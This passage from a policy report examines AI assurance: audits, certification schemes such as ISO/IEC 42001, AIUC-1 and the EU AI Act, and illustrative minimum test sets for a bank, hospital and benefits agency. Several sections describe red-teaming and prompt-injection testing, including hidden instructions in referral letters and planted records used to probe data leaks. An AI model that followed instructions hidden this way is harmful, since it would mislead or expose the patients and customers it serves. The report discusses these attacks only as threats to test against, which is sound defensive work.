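Defenders of self-assessment can reply that auditors, courts and published records provide outside scrutiny. Auditors have the best record so far. Inspectors at the IRS, the SBA and the VA each found a gap, and the agencies agreed to fix most of what the inspectors found. Auditors also check the rule-makers, and GAO found that OMB's guidance gave direction on only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

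But auditors usually review a system after it is already in use, and they can recommend changes but not order them. They also depend on agencies to cooperate. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that during an 18-month GAO audit of how DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had handled data, four agencies gave incomplete information and two, the SBA and the VA, did not engage at all. That audit was not about AI rules.

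Courts, unlike auditors, can force an agency to stop using software. In Arkansas, a lawsuit over software that cut disabled people's hours of home care exposed a mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy, and the courts stopped the state from using it. But lawsuits are slow, and Robodebt ran for more than four years before one ended it. People also can't challenge software they don't know about. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant would probably need to show that the agency broke some other law, not just that it skipped a test.

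Published records make the other checks possible. FedScoop spotted Homeland Security's deletions only because the department had published an earlier version. But most entries describe a system in a single sentence, and agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026). An outsider can see that an agency removed a label but usually can't tell whether the removal was justified.

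Outside scrutiny is fairly good at finding missing documents and doubtful labels, but much worse at finding inaccurate systems. Canada's peer review comes closest to fixing this because an expert examines the system before launch, although the department chooses the expert. American agencies could do something similar by letting their inspector general choose the reviewer for systems that decide benefits or flag fraud. They could also publish the number of test cases and failures for each system, which would take almost no extra work if they had already run the tests.

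## Certificates and independent testers

Government auditors rarely measure accuracy, so a buyer who wants to know how accurate an AI system is can hire a specialist or choose a supplier that already holds a certificate. A certificate may cover how an organisation manages AI, what a person knows, or how well a product performs, and only the last kind can be based directly on a count of failures.

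### Management, products and people

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation states in writing which it has adopted and why it left out the others. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

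Suppose two companies sell tools that write discharge notes. One allows 1 in 50 notes to omit a change of medicine, and the other allows 1 in 1,000. Both write down their limit, test every release, keep the results and investigate whenever a release exceeds the limit. Both could earn the certificate, although the first company allows 20 times as many dangerous notes. The auditor checks that the company follows its testing procedure, but doesn't have to repeat the tests. The certificate is still useful, because a company with no test records and nobody in charge of errors should fail the audit. A buyer can also ask to see a certified company's test records.

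A useful performance certificate would state the version, the tasks, the number of independent cases and the failures. For example, it might record that version 4.2 caught every medication change in 3,000 randomly selected notes from several hospitals in May 2026. By the rule of three, that result supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 notes, but only for version 4.2 and similar hospitals.

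Certificates for people depend mostly on exams. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, for instance, sells a certificate in AI governance. An exam can show that an auditor knows the law and the vocabulary, but not that they examined the right system in a particular audit.

### The EU's route to market

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system can be sold. High-risk systems include those that score people's credit, set prices for life and health insurance, or help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body.

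The list is narrower than it sounds and might not cover any of the three products from the first chapter. The bank's chatbot answers questions about accounts but doesn't score anyone's credit. The agency's chatbot explains the rules but doesn't decide claims. The hospital's drafting tool is covered only if it is a medical device in a high enough class.

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. They must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, but the declared figure may be the most useful number a buyer gets, because the buyer can repeat the test on its own cases.

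For credit, insurance and benefits, the maker assesses the system itself. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A CE mark on a credit-scoring system therefore won't mean an outsider has tested it. Medical devices that need outside approval go to a notified body, a certifier that a national government has authorised. Some biometric systems, which identify or classify people by features such as their faces, also need a notified body unless the maker follows the EU's harmonised standards in full.

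Harmonised standards turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a maker that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that the maker meets the matching duties unless they find otherwise. One of the first is EN 18286, on quality management. BSI, the UK's national standards body and a seller of certification, announced the standard's publication on 23 July 2026 and wrote that it provides this presumption (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). In slides for a webinar two days earlier, BSI (2026) noted that the Official Journal had not yet cited the standard, so a company that wants to rely on the presumption should check for the citation.

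A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough under the Act, and the same slides help to explain why. The Act requires a maker to design, verify and validate each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's processes and lets the organisation choose its controls. EN 18286 follows the Act more closely, but it is still a management standard. It can require a lender to test its credit model without setting a limit on wrong refusals.

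An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late and each maker would have had to guess what counted as compliance. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, people who apply for loans or benefits have to rely on older laws.

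### What the commercial schemes test

Companies can already buy several kinds of assurance, but most descriptions of these schemes come from organisations that profit from them.

BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The biometrics scheme prepares makers for the EU market. BSI is accredited to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes the work as evaluating technical documents, quality management and supporting evidence. That evidence may include the maker's test results, but reviewing them is different from running new tests. The scheme for language-model performance is closer to what a hospital or benefits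 agency needs. Before relying on one of its certificates, a hospital or agency should ask which tasks BSI tested, on how many cases, and what score would have failed.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, includes more direct testing. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls and involves an annual audit with technical retests every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance lists tests for invented content, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs.

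The control in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* requires a company to have qualified outsiders test its agent for invented content at least every three months, keep records of the testers' independence and report the results. The testers' scope and methods depend on the company's list of risks, so two certified agents may have undergone very different tests. According to LatticeFlow, a similar control covers harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but a company that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions between tests.

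Zeltser, a security executive, finds three structural weaknesses in AIUC-1. The framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The supplier also chooses the auditor. Most importantly, AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. This incentive should work for a payment agent that sends money to a thief, since the bank will file a claim. It works less well for an agent that talks people out of applying for benefits, because those people are unlikely to sue and the insurer may never have to pay.

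According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests their products. This probably makes the products safer, but it weakens AIUC's independence as a tester. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks and that the certificate lasts 12 months.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's members sell SOC 2 examinations. A month later, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced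 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A bank that uses BlackLine should find out which of BlackLine's agents the audit covered and whether the bank has connected the same tools.

Large accounting firms offer their own assurance services. PwC UK (2025) began selling independent assurance over AI controls alongside its existing advice on managing AI risks. PwC describes the two services as distinct, but a client should still ask whether the firm advised on the controls it would examine.

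Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which also uses the initials BSI, instead publishes criteria that others can use. Its criteria for finance cover data quality, documentation and model selection, and link each point to the EU's AI Act, according to the consultancy iason (2025). The office has a separate catalogue for public administration. usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* praises the catalogues for combining auditing with technical security tests, though usd AG sells both services.

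| Scheme | Who earns money from it | What the assessor does | What a buyer should still ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiers, including BSI | Audits how an organisation manages AI | How often does the product fail? |
| BSI biometrics | BSI | Reviews documents, quality management and evidence | Did the tests include people like our customers? |
| BSI language-model performance | BSI | Assesses performance | Which tasks, how many cases and what pass mark? |
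| AIUC-1 | AIUC and its auditors | Audits controls and tests an agent every quarter | Which agent and version, and how many failures? |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Accountants and AIUC | Adds an examination of the supplier's service controls | Did the assessor also help to design the controls? |

### Hospitals and private laboratories

The Joint Commission accredits thousands of US hospitals and other healthcare organisations, and charges them for it. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on AI. They asked hospitals to set up governance, protect patients' data, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. They planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate.

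Such a certificate would cover the hospital, not the tools it buys. That could do more good than certifying tools alone, because many dangers arise when the tools are used on the ward. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had no formal way to track the risks of its chat tools, and following this guidance would have exposed the gap. But a hospital could have a committee, a training course and a reporting form and still use a discharge-note tool that omits one in 50 changed doses.

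In December 2023, several CHAI leaders and two federal health officials proposed in *JAMA* a national network of private "assurance laboratories" to test AI tools. A laboratory with records from many hospitals could test a tool on rare conditions and small groups of patients, which a rural hospital could not do alone.

Critics feared that large companies and famous hospitals would judge their smaller competitors. Google and Microsoft belonged to CHAI, and some hospitals that might run laboratories also develop AI. Republican members of Congress raised these concerns with the FDA in 2024, and officials in the second Trump administration have since criticised CHAI too. CHAI's draft rules for laboratories, from October 2024, required them to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure would not give a start-up another laboratory to use if its examiner was also a rival.

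A laboratory's results may also not hold at other hospitals, as happened with Epic's own figures for its sepsis model. A central laboratory could still save hospitals a lot of work by rejecting the worst tools, as long as each hospital tests the rest on its own patients.

### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024. It valued the market at about £1 billion and thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent firms make up only a small part of the market. In its 2025 roadmap, the government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to work on a code of ethics, the skills assurers need, and the information clients should give them. The roadmap didn't create a government certificate for AI products.

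That group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, began work in June 2026 with BCS, the British professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Starting with the people who do the testing makes some sense, because nobody can certify products consistently until testers agree on how to test them. But assurance firms already complain about access to information, so the consortium's work on that may matter more than its code of ethics.

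### The White House arrangements

The US government has made two voluntary arrangements with the companies that develop foundation models. The first came from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated firms may come to treat the result as a seal of inspection. The administration announced in August that the framework was final, but it hadn't released the metrics or said publicly which results it would disclose. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

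Banks would be unwise to treat this as a seal of approval, because the tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, and a bank mainly needs to know whether a thief can turn its own payment agent against it. Early access may be more useful. The order also encourages developers to let certain operators of critical infrastructure try models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If large banks are among them, they could spend those 30 days testing the new model in their own products.

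The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation.

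In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor, so stricter rules for assessors could bring it business, but the objection is sound. Desai also thinks the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls it examines "deserves scrutiny". By that standard AIUC deserves scrutiny too, although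 Desai calls AIUC's joint offering with the AICPA a promising step.

Even a rigorous audit under the accord would mostly cover dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right fees.

### Whether outsiders should do the testing

One argument for independent testing is that buyers often can't test products themselves. A small hospital can't pay doctors for 500 hours of marking, and according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, developers rarely let businesses inspect their software. The supplier could do the tests, but it loses sales if it reports bad results. One good independent test could also serve hundreds of buyers, as long as they use the product in the same way.

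The supplier usually pays the tester, which makes certificates less reliable. Suppose a product deserves to fail, but each tester has a 20% chance of passing it. A supplier that can try three testers in turn, and mention only the one that passes it, has a 49% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.8³), if the testers' mistakes are independent. Testers who want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated.

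Certification can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers and send more staff to the committees that write standards. If every hospital demands an expensive certificate, that could keep a small company's better product off the market.

Testers also lack agreed measures, so a buyer can't tell whether one certified chatbot is safer than another. The international standards bodies are still drafting guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists the draft as open for comments until 3 November 2026.

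### What earlier audits achieved

New York City has required audits of AI in hiring since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race every year, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between those rates and doesn't require the employer to fix a gap. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

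The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its audit mandate for hiring software in December 2025. The city department responsible had received just two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline were sent to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Evidently, someone has to check which companies have skipped the audit, and rejected applicants can't do this because they rarely know that software screened them.

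A certificate can be wrong even when the certifier audits the manufacturer. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. EU law now requires unannounced visits to medical device makers. An AI supplier can cheat similarly by giving the auditor a more careful version of the model than customers get. A tester can make this harder by buying access under another name.

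Weak certificates may attract dishonest companies. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe didn't check enough to keep them out.

The best evidence that audits can work comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 of these factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit,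 and the factories then polluted less. A financial supervisor or a hospital regulator could copy this arrangement by collecting fees from AI suppliers and choosing the testers itself.

Public test results can also lead companies to fix their software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. When researchers repeated the test a few months later, the rate had fallen to 1.5%, and the other two companies had also improved. The researchers hadn't needed permission or payment from the companies, and they published error rates rather than a certificate. But the companies knew which test to prepare for, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to other photographs.

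No published study has shown that AI certificates lead to fewer harms. The certificates are new, and comparing certified companies with others wouldn't show whether certification helps, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply. A certifier with a waiting list could test this fairly by auditing a random half of the applicants first. A year later, an independent tester could compare how often the products in each half fail.

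## What a minimum set of tests could contain

Buyers could compare certified products more easily if every tester ran the same basic tests. Singapore's government, NIST and an independent researcher have each proposed part of such a set. None of the proposals includes pass marks that would apply to every bank, hospital or public agency.

### Singapore's starter kit

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.0 of its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which followed the Singapore pilot. This version adds biased decisions to the four risks the kit originally covered. Testers first check the finished product's answers as users would see them. They then test parts such as the filters and the document search, because a product that finds the wrong document can still give the right answer, but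 may answer wrongly next time.

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark. Each organisation sets its own before testing, and should change it afterwards only with evidence and a written record. IMDA recommends allowing no failures on test questions about illegal content or topics such as self-harm. In other cases, an organisation can compare the product with the staff who do the job now, similar products, the underlying model or the product's previous version.

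Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass, although the prompts are designed to provoke bad replies, so ordinary users would see fewer. A single piece of harmful specialised advice warrants an investigation whatever the score.

The kit's main weakness is the number of test cases it recommends. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases when the risk is high. By the rule of three, even 200 prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5%. Samples of this size will reveal common faults but are too small to justify releasing a tool that writes discharge notes.

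Testers using the kit measure omissions by dividing the number of accurate claims in an answer by the number of claims in the expected answer, so a high score can hide one dangerous omission, as it can on HealthBench. IMDA points out that correctness may take priority over completeness in a question-answering product, because users can ask again. But a claimant who has never heard of an exception to a rule won't know to ask about it.

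### A framework for regulated software

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six risks: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and attacks or misuse. Each risk has matching tests. To look for leaks, testers plant fictitious names and record numbers in the product's documents, then try to make the product reveal them. To look for bias, they change one detail about a patient, such as age, and compare the replies. When a red team finds an attack that works, testers add it to the permanent test set.

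Zhou gives more attention than IMDA to retesting after a change. A team keeps a fixed set of important cases and reruns it whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or much of the document collection changes. Switching to a new model supplier might require the full set and fresh red-teaming, while a small edit to a prompt might require only part of the set.

Test results also determine whether a new version can be released. Zhou wants organisations to decide in advance which results block a release, which lead to further review and which start an incident response, but leaves them to set the numerical thresholds. Zhou's framework draws on experience with one product, an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, and nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations.

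### NIST's drafts

NIST has written more about how to test than about what to test. Its draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, but doesn't recommend a particular set of tests for hospitals or banks. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft sets out four stages for designing a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty in test scores more precisely than current methods, as NIST showed with data on 22 language models. NIST's pilot programme, ARIA, combines experts' marking with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

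Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated benchmark runs should be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats them as an option to weigh against cost. It also recommends that reports include the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the models became only slightly more consistent, more robust to rewording and better at predicting their own failures. Newer models may have closed some of this gap. The researchers also argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone.

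Governments have had the same difficulty agreeing on what a score means. An international network of ten members, including the US, the UK and Singapore, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results.

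### Where the proposals overlap

The FDA's ten elements and the US federal minimum practices fill some of the gaps:

| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA's starter kit | Accuracy, bias, harmful content, leaks, attacks | Appeals, AI agents, most testing with users |
| Zhou's framework | Omissions, scope, leaks, bias, attacks, changes | Numbers of cases, appeals |
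| NIST's drafts | How to design, run and report tests | Which tests a given sector needs |
| FDA's ten elements | Escalation, missing facts, scope, communication, different groups | Leaks, appeals |
| US federal minimum practices | Real-world testing, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | Which failures to test for |

IMDA, Zhou and the FDA agree that testers should examine the finished product, look for biased or uneven results, and try to make the product fail. Only the federal practices require a way to appeal, probably because they apply to decisions about people's rights. A hospital or bank that followed only a technical checklist could easily forget that the people affected need a way to get a wrong answer corrected.

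### One standard or several

Supporters of a common set of tests point out that the same faults occur in every sector. A model can invent a fact or follow a hidden instruction in a bank as easily as in a hospital, and the same supplier may sell to both. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes the starter kit as suitable for all sectors. Zhou thinks that the six risks apply equally to finance and that other industries would mainly need new scenarios and test materials.

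Others want separate standards because the harms, attackers and legal duties differ by sector. For example, a lender must give reasons for a refusal, and a hospital must protect patients who may be too ill to notice a mistake. Even IMDA has no core benchmark for biased decisions or data leaks, because both depend on what the product does and what data it can access. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts NIST's custom assessments with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) mentions efforts in specific fields to speed adoption of national AI standards.

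A case in the starter kit offers some evidence for separate standards. The testing firm Advai attacked CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks possible scams. Among other prompts, Advai used about 400 from two public collections and 386 it wrote itself. The public prompts gave a quick first impression, but Advai needed its own to look for weaknesses specific to the service, such as its handling of doctored content.

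For its *Industry temperature check* (2022), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked firms what barriers they faced. Participants complained that assurance providers used different measures, which made it hard to choose between them. Financial firms said their most pressing barriers included a lack of skills, unfamiliarity with testing methods and standards, and uncertainty about regulation. Respondents who worked on self-driving vehicles gave regulatory uncertainty a low priority.

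A common standard would help with inconsistent measures and unfamiliar methods. It would help less with regulatory uncertainty, because only a financial regulator can tell a bank which evidence it will accept. Survey participants generally wanted heavier testing for riskier uses, which either approach would allow. The survey predates the widespread use of chatbots, and its detailed sector studies didn't include healthcare or government.

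Separating the parts of the standard that can be shared from those that must vary resolves much of the disagreement. The names of the failures, the methods for finding them and the report format can be the same everywhere, but the test questions, pass marks, expert judges and remedies have to differ. NIST's planned testing standard has a similar structure, with a general framework that people adapt to specific systems. Singapore's testing sandbox also adds considerations such as health and financial harm to the AI Verify Foundation's list of common risks.

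A bank and a hospital can both run a test that plants fictitious records in the same way. Each has to run it on its own product rather than rely on the other's result, because document search and other additions can change how safely the model behaves.

### One model in three deployments

The bank, hospital and benefits agency from the first chapter show how the numbers might differ across three products that share one model. The hospital's tool still drafts discharge notes, and the agency's adviser still explains who qualifies for benefits. The bank now has a hardship assistant that tells customers behind on a loan which reduced-payment plans they can request.

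The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and no regulator has set them. Each cell gives the pass mark, the number of test cases and how many may fail, the judge, and what the organisation does if the product fails (the stopping rule).

| Test | Bank's hardship assistant | Hospital's discharge-note drafter | Benefits adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task accuracy | Under 2% wrong (2 allowed in 320 enquiries); hardship staff; no release | Under 1% with a false clinical fact (2 in 630 notes); doctors; no release | Under 1% misstate a rule (2 in 630 enquiries); benefits officials; no release |
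| Harmful omission | Under 1% leave out a plan's cost (0 in 300); debt-charity advisers; no release | Under 0.1% omit a medicine change (0 in 3,000); a program, then pharmacists; no release | Under 0.5% omit a benefit or exception (0 in 600); welfare-rights advisers; no release |
| Staying in scope | Under 5% recommend new borrowing (0 in 60); compliance staff; block the topic | Under 1% add new medical advice (0 in 300); doctors; no release | Under 2% promise or refuse a payment (0 in 150); benefits officials; block the topic |
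| Escalation to a person | Under 1% miss a mention of suicide or abuse (0 in 300); crisis-trained staff; no release | Under 2% fail to flag conflicting records (0 in 150); pharmacists; doctors write such notes | Under 1% miss someone without food or shelter (0 in 300); welfare-rights advisers; no release |
| Subgroup performance | Under 5% wrong in each of five groups (2 in 170 per group); hardship staff; staff serve that group | Under 5% seriously wrong in each of five groups (2 in 170 per group); doctors; doctors write those notes | Under 5% wrong in each of five languages (2 in 170 per language); bilingual officials; staff serve that language |
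| Repeatability | Under 5% offer different plans across five runs (0 in 60); a program; no release | Under 2% lose a medicine in any of five runs (0 in 150); a program; no release | Under 2% change the entitlement across five wordings (0 in 150); a program; no release |
| Attack resistance | No success in 500 attacks through messages and uploaded payslips; outside red team; repair, then face new attacks | No success in 200 referral letters with hidden instructions; security staff; stop reading outside letters | No false official statement in 300 attacks; outside red team; repair, then face new attacks |
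| Data leakage | No planted account revealed in 300 attempts; a program; cut access to accounts | No planted detail from another patient in 3,000 notes; a program; no release | No planted claim revealed in 300 attempts; a program; cut access to claims |
| Performance with real users | At most 10 points fewer suitable choices than with the phone line (620 people, half with each); hardship staff; no release | Doctors catch over 80% of planted omissions (13 misses in 100, one per doctor); pharmacists; redesign the checking | At most 5 points fewer correct answers than with current help (2,500 people, half with each); benefits officials; no release |
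| Appeal or explanation | Under 5% of test complaints fail to reach a person (0 in 60); auditors; no release | Under 5% of test corrections fail to reach the record and family doctor (0 in 60); records staff; no release | Under 2% of answers lack the rule's source or how to appeal (0 in 150); welfare-rights advisers; no release |
| Retesting after change | No new serious error in 300 stored cases after a new model or policy; hardship staff; restore the old version | None in 500 stored cases after a new model or record system; pharmacists; restore the old version | None in 300 stored cases, plus 100 on each new rule; benefits officials; switch off that topic |

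The tests with percentage limits on failures use enough cases that passing gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit, if the cases are independent and random. The subgroup tests use 99% because each product must pass for five groups. The trials with customers and claimants are large enough that a product exactly as good as the existing service has an 80% chance of passing. The figures for attacks measure only how hard the testers tried, because nobody knows how often real attackers will use the same methods.

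The hospital has the strictest limit on omissions because a medicine change left out of a draft can injure someone within days. It can test 3,000 cases because a program can compare the medicines in each draft with the pharmacy's list, so pharmacists mostly need to read the drafts that don't match. Staff should also read a sample of the matching drafts, in case the program missed something. No equally simple check exists for the benefits adviser's omissions, so experts have to read all 600 answers.

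The agency's limits on wrong answers and omissions are half the bank's because the agency's mistakes are harder to notice. People from outside the agency judge the omissions, because its own officials may share a mistaken reading of the rules.

The stopping rules differ too. If an update makes the hospital's tool worse, the hospital can return to the old version. The benefits agency can't do that after a change in the law, because the old version would explain the old rule. The agency has to switch off that topic and send people to staff until the new answers pass the tests.

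In IMDA's example of an internal medical chatbot, attacks and data leaks are lesser concerns because outsiders can't use the chatbot. That ranking may understate the risk for the hospital in the table, because its tool reads referral letters, and anyone who can get a letter into the record could hide an instruction in it.

A list this long will also reject some good products. The bank's tests for omissions, scope, escalation, repeatability and complaints allow no failures. A product whose true failure rate is a tenth of the permitted maximum would have about a 74% chance of passing each of these tests, but only about a 22% chance of passing all five. Allowing two failures in 630 cases on the omissions test, instead of none in 300, would raise the same product's chance of passing that test from 74% to 97%.

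### What small organisations can afford

The benefits adviser's tests for accuracy, omissions, scope, escalation, subgroups and appeals require experts to mark 2,680 answers, which would take about 220 hours at five minutes each. Using the same 630 enquiries to test accuracy, omissions and appeals would cut the total to about 160 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. A large agency can easily spare that time, but a small council with one benefits specialist can't.

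Councils that administer the same national benefit could share questions and marking criteria. They could also share results if they use the same configuration, though each would still need to check its local rules. If a council runs 60 local enquiries and none fail, it can rule out a failure rate above 5%. That many enquiries is enough to reveal a broken connection or an outdated local policy, but not a rare omission.

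The trial with users may be cheaper than it looks, partly because many councils could share one trial. Paying 2,500 participants the £2.25 each that the Oxford researchers paid would cost about £5,600. Writing and marking the scenarios would also take time.

A small hospital will struggle to find enough patients. If it discharges five people a day, it will take 20 months to produce 3,000 notes, and it may not have 100 doctors to check notes with planted omissions. It could pool cases with other hospitals that use the same product and record system. It could also narrow the task by having ordinary software copy the medicine list from the pharmacy record, so that the model writes only the rest of the note. The hospital would then need to show that the pharmacy record is up to date when the patient leaves, which is easier.

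Small banks face some of the same limits. In CDEI's survey, small firms said they lacked the money and expertise for assurance, and suggested a library of free tools. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have since produced Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for running tests. IMDA recommends that organisations with little money run the full test set once and repeat only the cases with borderline results. It also suggests red-teaming for those that can't afford to build a benchmark, though red-teaming won't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

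Some organisations mainly need help getting started. CREX, a start-up described in the kit, estimates hotels' carbon emissions. It didn't know which risks to test for, so it began by listing how people would use the product and what could go wrong in each case. A small bank could do this in an afternoon and might find that it can skip some tests, for example because its chatbot has no access to customers' accounts.

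### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

Once a regulator publishes a minimum, suppliers have a reason to do no more than it requires. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. Assessment questions become checkboxes, and managers approve the results.

Simple grades make this more likely. The instructions in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* let the tester choose the number of prompts, and the toolkit then grades the product from A to E. Ten prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 25%, but an A from ten prompts looks just as reassuring to a buyer as an A from 3,000. A report that said "0 failures in 10 cases" would be much harder to misuse.

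Having no minimum is probably worse, because some organisations then test very little or keep no record. A published minimum would at least give auditors something definite to check.

Regulators can discourage suppliers from treating the minimum as a ceiling. They can require suppliers to publish their failure counts, so that a product with one failure in 5,000 cases gets credit for beating the pass mark. They can also keep the test questions private. IMDA suggests that a new version should be at least as safe as the last one. This would also raise the standard over time, though chance alone will make some good updates score slightly worse than the versions they replace.

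Each organisation should also add at least one test based on its own threat model or a recent near miss. A hospital's tool could pass all eleven tests in the table and still deliver its drafts too late, after the patients have gone home, a delay similar to the slow replies in Nairobi.
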